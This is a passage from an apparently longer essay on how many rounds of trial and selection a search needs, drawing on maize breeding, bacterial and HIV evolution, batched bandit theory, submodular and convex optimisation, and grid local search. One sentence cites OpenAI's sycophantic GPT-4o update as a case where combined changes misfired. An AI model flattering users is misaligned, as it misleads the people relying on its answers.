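Maize therefore shows a use for rounds that the switches don't, which is to bring known genes together in one plant. If gene effects mostly add up, one broad round of measurement can find many of them at once. Dudley describes a study in which researchers tested 500 lines descended from a cross between the high and low strains and found more than 50 regions of DNA that affect oil. But a breeder who knows the right version of every gene still needs many generations to combine them. An operator whose generator can write any candidate directly can skip this assembly and needs repeated rounds only to learn what to write.

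The gain per round can also vary widely. According to *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations*, Chinese breeders raised another maize population from 4.71% to 15.55% oil in 18 cycles of selection. The Illinois strain took about 65 generations to reach that level. Because the two programs started with different founding stock, the comparison can't establish why one was faster, but it shows that the task didn't require a century of rounds.

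### Why a thousand times the population is not much faster

Bacteria mostly copy themselves rather than mixing their genes as maize plants do, so two useful mutations that arise in different cells can't easily end up in the same cell. In *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, Desai and Fisher calculate how the speed of adaptation depends on population size under these conditions. In their basic model, each of N individuals has a chance U per generation of acquiring a beneficial mutation. Every such mutation raises the growth rate by the same amount, s, and the effects of mutations in the same lineage add up.

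In a small population, useful mutations are rare. They arise N × U times per generation, and each escapes accidental extinction with a probability of about s. A successful mutation therefore appears about once every 1/(N × U × s) generations, and it takes over the population before the next one arrives. Since each one adds s to the growth rate, growth rates rise per generation by

v = N × U × s².

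Doubling the population doubles the speed, so breadth is as good as time.

In a large population, new mutations arrive before the earlier ones have taken over, and the lineages compete. Suppose the fittest group is q mutations ahead of the average. It grows to dominate the population in about 2 ln(N × s)/(q × s) generations, and by then it has raised the average by q × s. Meanwhile it takes about ln(s/U)/(q × s) generations for that leading group to produce a still fitter mutant. The average and the leaders have to advance at the same speed in the long run, and equating the two speeds gives

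q ≈ 2 ln(N × s) / ln(s/U), and v ≈ 2s² ln(N × s) / [ln(s/U)]².

The speed of adaptation now grows only with the logarithm of the population. Suppose each individual has a one in 100,000 chance per generation of acquiring a mutation that speeds up growth by 1%. A population of a thousand adds one such mutation about every 10,000 generations, a population of a million adds one every 260, and a population of a billion adds one every 150. The first thousandfold increase in population makes adaptation almost 40 times as fast, but the second makes it less than twice as fast again.

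Most of the extra beneficial mutations are lost because they occur in individuals that are already behind the leaders, and those lineages will die out. A larger population helps only indirectly, by letting the leaders get further ahead before the average catches up. In the example, their lead grows from 2.7 mutations to 4.7. Experiments with asexual budding yeast at different population sizes and mutation rates fit this theory.

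Too little breadth can also limit a search. Ruelens and de Visser (2021), in *Clonal Interference and Mutation Bias in Small Bacterial Populations in Droplets*, evolved *E. coli* against an antibiotic for about 100 generations in droplets, with effective populations of about 27,000 cells. Bacteria with normal mutation rates adapted only through mutations that disabled genes. These mutations are common because many different changes can break a gene, while a specific improvement may never occur among so few cells.

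Sexual reproduction preserves some beneficial mutations that would otherwise be lost, by combining them in the same genome. *Yeast study offers evidence of superiority of sexual reproduction versus cloning* (2016) reports that sex speeds adaptation in yeast by reducing competition between lineages. It also separates good mutations from bad ones. In the study's asexual populations, substantially harmful mutations spread to every cell because they shared a genome with helpful ones.

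An operator can also merge the best parts of many candidates instead of keeping one winner. Merging a thousand separate improvements to a program may deliver most of their benefits in a single round if their effects add together. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update may be a case where the effects of combined changes did not.

### When one mutation is not enough

HIV shows how quickly a larger single round fails once a task requires several changes at once. *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection* (Perelson and Ribeiro, 2013) reports that the virus infects about 100 million cells a day in a chronically infected patient, with about 3 × 10^-5 copying errors per letter of its genome. About two-thirds of these errors are substitutions of one letter for another. If the three possible replacements are equally likely, a particular substitution occurs about once in 150,000 infections.

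That is roughly 670 times a day, so a virus that needs one substitution to resist a drug will usually have found it before the patient takes the first pill. Two particular substitutions in the same copying event occur about once in 225 days, and three occur about once in 92,000 years. Each additional requirement multiplies the wait by 150,000. To produce the triple mutant every day, the virus would have to infect more than 3 × 10^15 cells daily, far more than a human body contains. (These are waits for simultaneous mutations. The virus can also acquire them one by one if the intermediate forms survive, and several different mutations may give resistance to the same drug.)

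The history of HIV treatment mostly follows this arithmetic. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021) reports that when doctors gave the drugs singly, resistance evolved in nearly all patients within six months. Combinations of three drugs, introduced in 1995, turned a fatal disease into a chronic one. In principle, a virus that resists one drug gains nothing, because the other two still stop it from spreading. The combination thus changes the virus's search from one that rewards partial progress to one that rewards almost nothing short of resistance to all three drugs.

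Feder and colleagues describe a trial of 327 patients on three drugs, in which resistance appeared in 79 patients (24%) within two years. Only eight of the 79 had virus that resisted all three drugs. Another 35 had virus that resisted one drug, which was always lamivudine. The virus had apparently developed resistance to one drug at a time and in a preferred order, which should have been impossible if all three drugs were working everywhere in the body.

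Feder and colleagues consider two explanations, both of which let resistance evolve in steps again. A patient who misses doses may for a while have only the longest-lasting drug in the blood. Some drugs also reach places such as the brain better than others do, so a virus there may be exposed to only one drug. In either case, a single mutation helps the virus multiply, and any of its many descendants can then acquire the next mutation. Another arm of the trial replaced one of the three drugs with a longer-lasting, better-penetrating one, and resistance appeared in only 19 of 326 patients (6%).

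The researchers then simulated 1,500 patients under each explanation. Missed doses produced stepwise resistance in the right order, but nearly all of it appeared in the first year, whereas real patients remain at risk for many years. Uneven drug penetration also produced lasting risk, but only for lamivudine. Neither explanation fits all the observations, and Feder and colleagues caution that uneven drug levels may exist without being the cause. The stepwise pattern itself is well supported, since they also found it in a database of 6,717 patients.

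In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) directly tested the importance of intermediate steps in an experiment with bacteria. They built a dish 120 by 60 centimeters, called the MEGA-plate, and divided it into bands with rising doses of an antibiotic. For trimethoprim, the doses were 0, 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 times what would stop ordinary *E. coli*. The bacteria spread across the drug-free band and stopped at the first dose. Then a resistant mutant appeared, crossed the boundary, and fanned out until its descendants reached the next dose. The bacteria spread across the band with the highest dose in ten days and became 10,000 times as resistant as their ancestors. With a second drug, ciprofloxacin, they became 100,000 times as resistant in 12 days.

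Baym and colleagues then removed the intermediate doses. When the drug-free band bordered directly on the high dose, the bacteria failed to cross with either drug. A few partly resistant mutants grew where the drug had diffused across the boundary, but they got no further. Adding a single middle band let the bacteria through, unless its dose was too high. In the middle band, a partly resistant mutant could multiply until there were enough copies for a second rare mutation to occur. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* describes a later experiment in which bacteria crossed a series of rising ampicillin doses within nine days and became more than 400 times as resistant.

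The bacteria that fit on one plate failed to make the direct jump, but a vastly larger plate might have produced a mutant that could. Baym and colleagues note that a wider front would supply more mutations. The experiment shows that a middle step can substitute for some unknown, and probably very large, increase in population.

Good candidates on the plate were also lost because of where they arose. Some of the most resistant mutants appeared behind the advancing front, where their relatives had already used up the food, so they stayed there. When the researchers moved several of them ahead of the front, these mutants grew at doses that had stopped the leaders. An operator can avoid this loss by comparing every candidate before choosing the next incumbent, instead of building on the first one to pass a threshold.

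### Jumping across a valley

A large population can sometimes reach a helpful combination of mutations even if no intermediate survives. Suppose two mutations are helpful together but the first is harmful alone, which biologists call a *fitness valley*. If each mutation has a one in 100,000 chance of occurring and the first kills its carrier, both must occur at once, which has a chance of one in 10 billion. A population of 10 billion will produce about one such double mutant per generation.

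Suppose two mutations, each with probability 1 in 100,000, are useful only together. Producing both at once requires a population of about 10^10. If the first mutation were useful alone, a population of 100,000 would produce each mutation in about one generation, with some time in between for the first to spread. The single jump therefore requires as many individuals as 100,000 rounds at the smaller size. If three mutations have to coincide, the required population rises to 10^15. In general, if each mutation has probability μ, every skipped step multiplies the necessary population by 1/μ. The real requirement is higher because new mutants often die out by chance.

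A smaller population is enough if the intermediate form can survive for a while. Suppose the first mutation reduces growth by 10%. Lineages that carry it then last about ten generations on average, which gives the second mutation about ten times as many chances to occur, and a population of a billion is enough. Biologists call this *stochastic tunneling*, because most of the population never enters the valley. *Deterministic and stochastic regimes of asexual evolution on rugged fitness landscapes* estimates the wait as at least 1/(N × μ² × L) generations, where N is the population size, μ is the mutation rate, and L is the number of sites that can mutate, any of which may offer a way out of the valley. With the paper's values, the wait is about a thousand generations, and doubling the population halves it.

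*Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) explains that very small populations can also cross a valley when a harmful mutation spreads by chance, moving the whole population down into the valley, from where it continues. This happens when the population size times the loss of fitness is around one, which for a 1% loss means about a hundred individuals. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (2014) reports that, as long as this is the only route, larger populations are less likely to cross because they eliminate harmful mutations more reliably. Adding individuals can therefore make crossing harder at first, before further increases make it easier.

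Handel and Rozen (2009), in *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, found a related trade-off in simulations of landscapes with many peaks. Large populations climbed faster but often got stuck on a low peak, while smaller populations wandered more and could find higher peaks. An operator with a budget of a million candidates per round could try to get both advantages by running many separate searches, each with its own incumbent, and letting some continue from a candidate that scores slightly worse.

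Merging candidates helps a lot when effects add up, but it can greatly slow the crossing of a fitness valley, where two mutations are harmful separately and beneficial together. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher calculated that when recombination is frequent and the single mutants are at a substantial disadvantage, the crossing time grows exponentially with population size, because recombination keeps breaking up the rare double mutants by pairing them with ordinary partners. A low rate of recombination can instead shorten the crossing by up to several orders of magnitude compared with no recombination.

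All these estimates assume that changes occur blindly and independently, as mutations do. A programmer who adds a required argument to a function also updates every line that calls it, because doing only half of the job would break the program. A language model can do the same in a single candidate. If it makes the right pair of changes once in a thousand attempts, a thousand candidates should contain about one success, however bad either change would be alone. The number of candidates needed to find several changes that work together then depends less on how many changes there are than on how often the model produces them together.

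## Which searches need only a few rounds?

Researchers have measured the value of extra rounds most exactly for the *multi-armed bandit*, the problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs, such as which of several ads to show each visitor. A bandit search starts and ends with the same K options, so its rounds serve only to find out which is best, whereas rounds of breeding also produce new candidates.

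The usual measure of failure is *regret*, the sum over all trials of the difference between the best option's average payoff and the average payoff of the option tried. If an operator shows an ad with a 2% click rate a million times when the best ad has a rate of 2.65%, the regret is 6,500 clicks. Regret therefore includes the payoff lost during experimentation, which a comparison of final winners leaves out.

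In the ordinary bandit problem, the operator sees each result before choosing the next trial. In the *batched* version, results arrive only at the end of each batch, so a batch is what earlier sections called a round. T is still the number of rounds, and H is the total number of trials.

### Elimination in batches

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, analyze a method called batched successive elimination:

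1. Start with all K options in play.
2. In every round except the last, try each option still in play the same number of times.
3. After the round, compare the averages. If each surviving option has had m trials so far, drop any whose average trails the leader's by at least √(γ ln(HK)/m), where the constant γ sets how cautious the method is.
4. Spend the whole last round on the option with the best average.

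The threshold in step 3 falls as evidence accumulates. In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 50,000 trials and three options with average payoffs of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, with γ set to 1. For three rounds, their formula sets the first round to end after about 480 trials and the second after about 10,700. At the end of the first round, each option has had about 160 trials and the threshold is 0.27, so the two weaker options, which are only 0.1 worse than the best, are rarely dropped. At the end of the second, each has had about 3,550 trials and the threshold is 0.058, so both are usually dropped. The remaining 39,300 trials then go to the best option.

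The expected regret is about 710, because two-thirds of the first 10,700 trials went to options that were 0.1 worse than the best. Choosing at random throughout would give an expected regret of about 3,300. In the simulations, four rounds performed nearly as well as an algorithm that updated after every trial.

### How fast the penalty shrinks

Gao and colleagues prove that with T rounds the worst-case regret grows as

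√K × H^(1/(2 − 2^(1−T))).

With an update after every trial (full adaptivity), regret grows as √(K × H). No method with round sizes fixed in advance can beat the batched rate by more than logarithmic factors. Choosing each round's size based on earlier results can improve that rate by at most a factor of T². The table omits √K, constants and logarithms.

| Rounds (T) | Power of H | Regret, a million trials | Regret, a billion trials |
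|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 | 139,000 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 | 44,000 |
| Full adaptivity | 1/2 | 1,000 | 32,000 |

For a million trials, the second round removes 99% of the regret, and the third removes almost three-quarters of what is left. After five rounds, using the other 999,995 opportunities to update would remove only a fifth of the remaining regret.

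Evidence from t trials can distinguish options whose payoffs differ by more than about 1/√t. Any option still in play after t trials is therefore worse than the best by at most about that much, so a next round of length L loses at most about L/√t. If the operator is willing to lose √H in each round, where H is the total number of trials, L can be as large as √(H × t). For a million trials, the first four rounds can have 1,000, about 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000 trials, and the fifth uses the remainder.

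In powers of ten, those rounds are 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625, so each covers half the remaining distance to 6. A search with a trillion trials starts twice as far away, at a distance of 12, and needs only one more halving. Squaring the number of trials, H, therefore adds one round, so the number of rounds grows as log log H, the logarithm of the logarithm of H.

The table describes the worst case for each H, in which the options are just too close together to separate easily. If the gaps between options are fixed and fairly large, the regret of a fully adaptive search grows only as log H instead of √H, which is harder for a batched search to match. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2019) gives a method whose regret exceeds the fully adaptive level by a factor of about H^(1/T). For a million trials, this factor is 1,000 with two rounds and 10 with six. With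 six rounds, the method tries each surviving option ten times in the first round, a hundred times in the second, a thousand in the third, and so on. Matching full adaptivity by this stricter standard takes on the order of log H rounds, which is still a small number, since log₂ of a million is about 20.

### Smooth functions

In a bandit problem with separate options, trying one option gives no information about another. Many real searches have infinitely many options, but similar options give similar results. Someone tuning a machine-learning model, for example, can expect a tiny change in one setting to make little difference. Li and Scarlett (2021), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, show that such searches also need very few rounds.

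Their method fits a statistical model to the results to estimate how well each setting performs, with a margin of error. In each round it repeatedly picks the setting with the widest margin, then discards every setting whose most optimistic estimate is below the most pessimistic estimate of some other setting. The margins depend on which settings are tried, not on the results, so the operator can plan a whole round in advance. For H trials, the method finishes within log₂ log₂ H + 1 rounds, with the double logarithm rounded up, which is six rounds for a million trials and seven for a trillion. The rounds have to get larger, because with a fixed number of equal rounds, the first uses a fixed share of all the trials before any results are in, and regret then grows in proportion to H.

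A search that needs only a few rounds can still have high regret. For one standard family of functions, with smoothness ν and d adjustable settings, regret over H trials grows as H^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)). With ν = 2 and two settings, a million trials give a regret of about 10,000. With twenty settings, the regret is about 316,000, and full adaptivity would do no better, because the trials are spread too thinly over such a large space.

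Ma, Chen and Scarlett (2026), in *Batched Kernelized Bandits*, worked out the number of rounds needed almost exactly and found that harder functions need fewer. For a million trials, the limit of six rounds falls to four in the two-setting example and three in the twenty-setting one. They explain that a harder function requires larger rounds to learn anything, so fewer rounds fit within the same number of trials. They also confirmed that adjusting the round sizes during the search makes essentially no difference in the worst case.

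### Finding the winner when only the winner matters

Sometimes the operator wants only to identify the best option with high confidence and doesn't mind what happens during the experiment. The number of trials this takes is roughly the sum of 1/gap² over all the other options, where each gap is how far that option falls short of the best. Ordinary successive elimination quadruples the number of trials per option in each round, which halves the smallest gap it can detect. If the runner-up is worse by one part in a thousand, the method needs about ten rounds. Earlier work proved that nearly this many rounds are necessary in the worst case.

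Jin, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Breaking the log(1/∆2) Barrier*, found that many searches can still finish much sooner. Suppose there are a million options, of which the best has an average reward of 0.5, one rival averages 0.499, and the rest yield nothing. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ruling out the worthless options takes about four trials per option, or four million in all. The new method then allots about four million more trials to the survivors. With only two left, each gets about two million, and detecting a gap of 0.001 takes only about one million each. The search therefore finishes in a constant number of rounds, however many options it starts with.

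With a single round, the operator wouldn't know which two options deserved close attention, so every option would need about a million trials. That makes a trillion trials in total, instead of several million. A single parallel round can replace the last few rounds of this search, but it takes more than a hundred thousand times as many trials.

The method saves no rounds when the options thin out gradually, with a quarter as many remaining each time the gap halves. Eliminating each group then takes about as many trials as eliminating the next, so running that many trials again advances the search by only one step.

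### Agents that rarely talk

A batched search fixes every trial in a round beforehand. Deployed copies of a program could instead each adapt to their own results and periodically pool what they have learned. Karpov and Zhang (2023) study this arrangement in *Communication-Efficient Collaborative Regret Minimization in Multi-Armed Bandits*. Any batched method also works here, because the copies can divide each round's trials among themselves. The question is whether adapting between rounds of pooling makes the pooling unnecessary.

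For regret, it mostly doesn't. Agents that never communicate each have to discover the best option separately, so their total regret is proportional to the number of agents. Karpov and Zhang prove that reducing it by more than a logarithmic factor takes at least

log(total trials) / log(number of agents)

rounds of communication. A hundred agents making 10,000 trials each need at least three rounds, and a thousand agents making a thousand trials each need at least two. This is good news for the kind of pooling that Patel imagines, provided that the copies are choosing among the same options. A monthly exchange of results would be frequent enough for that.

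Freedom to adapt helps more when the agents only have to identify the best option. Karpov and Zhang cite an earlier result that the number of rounds then needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of agents. In the batched version, it must grow almost as fast as the logarithm of the number of options, and there may be many more options than agents.

### Choosing a set of options

Suppose an operator wants to pick 50 ads out of a million so that as many people as possible respond to at least one of them. A second ad aimed at dog owners adds less than the first did. Functions with such diminishing returns are called *submodular*, and the standard way to maximize them is the greedy method, which repeatedly measures the remaining ads and adds the one that helps most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value, and no method with a manageable number of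 measurements can guarantee more. But the greedy method needs a round for every ad it adds, so picking a larger set from a million options could take hundreds of thousands of rounds.

*An Exponential Speedup in Parallel Running Time for Submodular Maximization* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2018) gives a method that gets arbitrarily close to 63% in a number of rounds proportional to log n, where n is the number of options. The method adds large blocks of options instead of single ones. It draws random blocks from the options still under consideration and measures how much they add on average. If the average is too low, it discards every option that contributes little to a random block and tries again. A low average means that many options are weak, so the pool shrinks quickly. Once the average is high enough, the method adds a random block and starts on the next.

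Getting from close to very close takes many more rounds. In *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization*, Li, Liu and Vondrák (2020) prove that in the worst case, coming within ε of the 63% guarantee takes at least on the order of 1/ε rounds when ε is larger than about 1/log n. For smaller ε, their bound grows as 1/ε^(1/3), so making the shortfall 1,000 times smaller multiplies the bound by ten. In the problem they construct, the good options are hidden behind a series of layers, and each round of measurements can reveal only the next layer. This resembles the product whose switches show an effect only when all the earlier ones are right. In searches built entirely this way, running more trials per round does not remove the need for successive rounds.

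These are worst cases, and a related problem is easier. When there is no limit on the size of the set and adding an option can reduce the total, the best guarantee is half of the best possible value. Li and colleagues show that either a random set gets close to half, or a search can get more than half in a number of rounds that doesn't depend on n.

### What the theorems assume

All these results assume a fixed set of options that the search can cover. In the bandit formula, full adaptivity gives a regret of √(K × H), which equals H when there are as many options as trials, so the guarantee becomes worthless. Realistic noise makes coverage harder still. To detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points between two ads with click rates near 2%, at three standard errors, an operator needs about 88,000 showings of each. A million showings therefore cover about eleven ads. Structure can make a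 much larger set coverable. For example, when switches have additive effects, 201 trials cover 2^200 settings.

Payoffs also have to stay the same. Esfandiari and colleagues consider payoffs that can change arbitrarily from trial to trial. Regret, measured against the best single option in hindsight, is then at least on the order of the number of trials divided by the number of rounds. This is because an option that did well in one round may do badly in the next, and the operator can't switch until the round ends. For a million trials in five rounds, that is 200,000, compared with 1,250 when payoffs are stable. With ten options, matching full adaptivity takes at least about 300 rounds instead of a handful.

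The third requirement is that rounds come at suitable times. Gao and colleagues let the operator choose the schedule, but regulators, suppliers or release calendars often set it instead. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, study update times imposed from outside, such as irregular reviews of a clinical trial. When payoffs are stable, the increase in regret depends on how long a round is relative to all earlier rounds combined. If no round is much longer than that total, regret stays close to the fully adaptive level. A company that runs a pilot with 1,000 users and then commits the other 999,000 in one round has a ratio of about 1,000, which multiplies its worst-case regret by about √1,000, or 32.

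When payoffs change, Qiao and Wu find that regret scales with the square root of the sum of the squared round lengths. For ten rounds of 100,000 trials each, that square root is about 316,000. If one of the ten lasts for 900,000 trials, it exceeds 900,000, so one long round without updates can raise regret more than a schedule that is slow throughout.

### Unknown difficulty and limited memory

A good schedule also depends on how hard the problem is. A short first round is enough when one option is clearly better, and a longer one wastes trials, but a short round teaches the operator almost nothing when the options are nearly tied. A fully adaptive search can learn the difficulty as it goes without losing performance. Jiang and Ma (2025), in *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits*, calculate how much performance a batched search loses by not knowing the difficulty in advance,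 in a setting with two options whose payoffs depend on the visitor.

Suppose the payoffs vary smoothly with one characteristic of the visitor, such as age. For a million trials, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the formulas give a penalty factor of about 28 with two rounds, at least 4 with three, and at least 1.5 with five. The penalty disappears once the number of rounds is on the order of log log H, so an operator who doesn't know the difficulty has a good reason to run a fourth or fifth round.

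A search that uses few rounds also needs a large memory. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* that a search with K options and W bits of memory needs on the order of K/W rounds to come close to the best regret. The search has to learn roughly one bit about each option (whether it is any good), and it can carry only W bits from one round to the next. With a million options and a thousand bits of memory, it needs about a thousand rounds. Either limit alone does little harm, because a fully adaptive search can manage with a tiny memory and a search with plenty of memory can manage with log log H rounds.

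*Memory–Batch Trade-offs in Lipschitz Bandits* (Lyu and Huang, 2026) extends this to continuous settings. For a million trials, the number of rounds multiplied by the number of bits of memory must be at least about a hundred with one adjustable setting and a thousand with two, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 30 bits of memory, a search therefore needs only a few rounds in the first case but about 30 in the second.

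Computer memory is cheap, and a record of a million options fits on any phone. But an operator who keeps only the incumbent and its score imposes a memory limit on the search anyway. Without a list of the other candidates that might still be better, the operator has to test challengers one after another again. Keeping every result can save many rounds.

### Which deployed systems qualify?

Amazon's promotional message comes close to the ideal. Its 48 layouts did not change during the test, and a week is short enough for customers' tastes to stay roughly constant. A Facebook advertiser testing five wordings of an ad is in a similar position, but a small advertiser may not get enough clicks to tell them apart. Clinical trials often qualify too, since they compare a few treatments and the biology of a disease usually changes slowly. Even if each result takes two years, a decade allows five rounds,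 which is within 25% of full adaptivity according to the table.

News recommendation mostly lacks stable payoffs, because a headline that works on Monday may be stale by Tuesday. Political campaigns have the same problem over months. A recommender can also change its users' interests, as in the simulation by Krueger and colleagues, in which case the search itself changes the payoffs.

The full set of texts a language model could write fails the coverage test, but a fixed list of, say, a thousand drafts passes if the operator has enough users to measure them. Slow feedback then does little harm to the choice among those drafts. The bandit theorems do not cover the next step, in which the operator uses the results to write new drafts.

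This omission matters most for products with one deployed model. Five updates a year would be enough to choose among five finished versions of ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not have five finished versions at the start of the year. It built later versions partly from what users had done with earlier ones. In such a search, a company could have almost no regret relative to the best version on its original list and still fall far behind a competitor with faster feedback.

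## Which searches cannot be shortened by adding trials?

A bandit search can finish in a few rounds because every option is known from the start. In other searches, the results of one round determine what is worth trying in the next. Theorists measure this dependence by a problem's *adaptive complexity*, the number of rounds it needs when each round can include very many trials.

Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, define queries and rounds in the usual way. A *query* measures an unknown function at a chosen point, which amounts to a trial without noise. For a problem with n unknowns, a round can contain n² queries, n^10, or any other fixed power of n, but not exponentially many. With a thousand unknowns, n² is a million, while 2^n has 302 digits.

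The definition does not count computing between rounds, so a lower bound on rounds applies to every search that has to learn about the function by measuring it, no matter how much it computes.

### A slope that appears one part at a time

Balkanski and Singer studied *convex* functions, which are shaped like a bowl, so walking downhill never leads to a dead end. The standard way to find the bottom is *gradient descent*, which repeatedly measures the slope and takes a step downhill. If the bowl can have sharp creases, the error left after T steps shrinks only as 1/√T, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many steps. Balkanski and Singer proved that, over a certain range, no search can beat this rate, even if it measures millions of points at every step.

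Their proof uses functions whose adjustable settings are divided into T + 1 blocks. Each setting has a secret sign, plus or minus. A block's penalty rises when its settings lean toward their secret signs and falls when they lean away. The function reduces each later block's penalty by slightly more, then returns only the largest result. Reaching the function's minimum requires knowing the signs in every block.

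In the first round the search knows none of the signs. Any point it tries agrees with about half of the signs in each block, so all the penalties are close to zero, and the first block's is the largest because its discount is the smallest. The answers therefore contain information about the first block only. The second block's penalty starts to matter once the search has learned the first block's signs and reduced the first block's penalty. Extra guesses don't help, because in a block of a thousand settings, fewer than one random guess in a billion agrees with at least 60% of the signs. The same is true of the switches that show an effect only when all the earlier ones are right.

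With the function's steepness and the region's width both scaled to 1, and d settings, the error after T rounds is at least

1/(2√(T + 1)) − (T + ½) × log d / √d.

The first term matches gradient descent up to a constant. The second is negligible only while T is far below d^(1/3)/log d, the range in which the theorem holds. This range is narrower than the exponent suggests. With a million settings, the formula falls below zero after about ten rounds (using natural logarithms) and then gives no useful bound. Balkanski and Singer acknowledge that Nemirovski proved a similar result in 1994 for a region of a different shape.

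*Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) extended the range in which parallel queries don't significantly help to about √d rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and showed that they do help beyond it. The paper's method reaches an error of ε in about d^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) rounds, compared with 1/ε² for gradient descent. With a million settings (d = 1,000,000), and ignoring constants and logarithms, gradient descent needs 100 rounds to reach an error of 0.1, and parallel queries can't significantly reduce that. To reach an error of 0.01, gradient descent needs 10,000 rounds, while the parallel method needs only about 2,200. Each of those parallel rounds contains about ten billion queries, so the search finishes about five times as fast but makes about two billion times as many measurements.

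*Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) proves that even for smooth functions, which have no creases, a parallel search needs as many rounds as a search with one query per round, up to a logarithmic factor, if the function has enough settings and the parallel search doesn't make exponentially many queries per round. There are exceptions for functions with few settings and for functions that are sums of many parts that a search can measure separately at the same time.

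### Minimizing instead of maximizing

Approximately maximizing a submodular function, which has diminishing returns, takes few rounds, but minimizing one takes many more. A typical minimization problem is to divide a network's nodes into two groups with as few links as possible between the groups.

Chakrabarty, Chen and Khanna (2021), in *A Polynomial Lower Bound on the Number of Rounds*, proved that minimization over sets drawn from n elements takes at least n^(1/3) rounds, up to logarithmic factors, if each round allows polynomially many queries. This holds even if the function has only integer values between −n and n and the search has to find only the lowest value, not the set that produces it. A single round is enough if it tries all 2^n sets.

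*Improved Lower Bounds for Submodular Function Minimization* (2022) raised the bound to n/(2C log₂ n) rounds when each round has n^C queries. For a million elements and a trillion queries per round, that is about 12,500 rounds. The proof arranges the elements in layers of about 80, and the search has to pick exactly the right 40 in one layer before any query can reveal anything about the next layer. There are about 10^23 ways to pick those 40, so a trillion queries will almost certainly miss. But each layer affects the function far less than the one before, and the effects of the last layers are so exponentially small that no real measurement of sales or clicks could detect them. The n^(1/3) bound doesn't have this weakness.

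If the function can take only a few values, running more queries in parallel becomes useful again. *Parallel Submodular Function Minimization* (2023) gives a two-round method for functions whose values are all whole numbers between −M and M. With n elements, it uses on the order of n^(M+1) queries. For a thousand elements, that is a million queries when M is 1, a billion when M is 2, and 10^33 when M is 10. When M is 10, a second method needs about 100 million queries in about 46 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

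### Walking downhill on a grid

These bounds show that many rounds are necessary, but they don't give the price of each round saved. Brânzei and Li (2021), in *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds*, calculated that price for a search on a grid. Suppose a machine has d dials with n positions each, and lower scores are better. The operator wants a *local minimum*, a setting that no single click of one dial can improve. With a fixed number of rounds T, the number of queries this takes in the worst case is on the order of

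n^((d^(T+1) − d^T)/(d^T − 1)).

Three dials with a thousand positions each have a billion possible settings. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Rounds | Total queries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 5,600,000 |
| 3 | 1,700,000 |
| 4 | 1,200,000 |
| 1,000 | at most 100,000 |
| about 31,600 (fully adaptive) | about 31,600 |

The two-round method cuts the grid into cubes about 178 positions wide and measures every setting on their surfaces. It then measures everything inside the cube with the lowest surface point. That cube must contain a local minimum, because a downhill walk from that point could leave the cube only through a lower surface point, and there is none. With more rounds, the method repeats the cutting inside the chosen cube, and the total number of measurements falls toward a million.

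Going much lower requires a different method, which Aldous proposed in 1983. The search first measures about 31,600 random settings in a single round, then walks downhill from the lowest. If there are a billion settings in total, only about 31,600 are below that starting point. Each step leads to a lower setting, so the walk can't take many more steps than that.

Adding a second round reduces the number of queries by a factor of almost 180. Going from four rounds to full adaptivity reduces it by a further factor of 38, but a fully adaptive search with weekly results would take about 600 years. An operator with slow feedback and three dials is therefore better off running two or three large rounds. With ten dials, this is no longer feasible, because one round takes 10^30 queries, two take about 2 × 10^27, and no fixed number of rounds reduces the total below 10^27. Even full adaptivity takes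 10^15 queries.

### Computing that has to happen in order

Steps can also depend on one another when no further measurement is involved. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy Sudoku at the same time, but extra people are little help with a hard one, because each square depends on others. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce *inherently serial* problems. Formally, a problem is inherently serial if it cannot be solved by circuits of simple logic gates whose width is polynomial in the size of the input and whose depth grows only as a power of the logarithm of that size. Most computer scientists believe that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

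Liu and colleagues hypothesize that many important tasks for AI, including mathematical reasoning, planning and the simulation of physical systems, are inherently serial, so more parallel computing alone won't be enough. To predict where colliding billiard balls will end up, for example, a computer has to calculate each collision before it can determine which comes next. They also cite an experiment on controlling a simulated humanoid, in which a neural network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096.

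A language model can add serial steps by writing a longer *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before answering. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compare one long chain with a vote among many short ones in *Let Me Think!*. The model is given a list of links between nodes in a network with two separate parts, and must decide which of two destination nodes is connected to a starting node. To make the analysis tractable, they assume that each step of reasoning looks up the neighbors of one node.

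In the simplest case, the network is two separate paths of 100 links each. A chain of 99 lookups always finds the answer. A chain of 49 or fewer is right exactly half the time, so a vote among any number of such chains is no better than tossing a coin.

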